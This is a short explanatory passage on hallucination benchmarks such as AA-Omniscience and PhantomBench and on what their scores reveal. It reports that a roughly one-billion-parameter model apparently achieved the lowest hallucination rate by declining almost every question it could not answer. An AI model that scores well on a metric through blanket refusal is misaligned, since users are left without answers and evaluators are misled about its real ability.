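A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of what a model has learned. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test in September, at 1%. Its name suggests it has only about a billion parameters, so it probably could not answer most of the questions and got its low rate by declining almost all of those.

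Newer models had appeared by late November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* compares them on other tests. AA-Omniscience also asks only about things that exist. PhantomBench covers things that don't, but the newest proprietary models it tested were from the Gemini 2.5 generation. Neither test shows how often a current frontier model would explain an invented term when asked what it meant.
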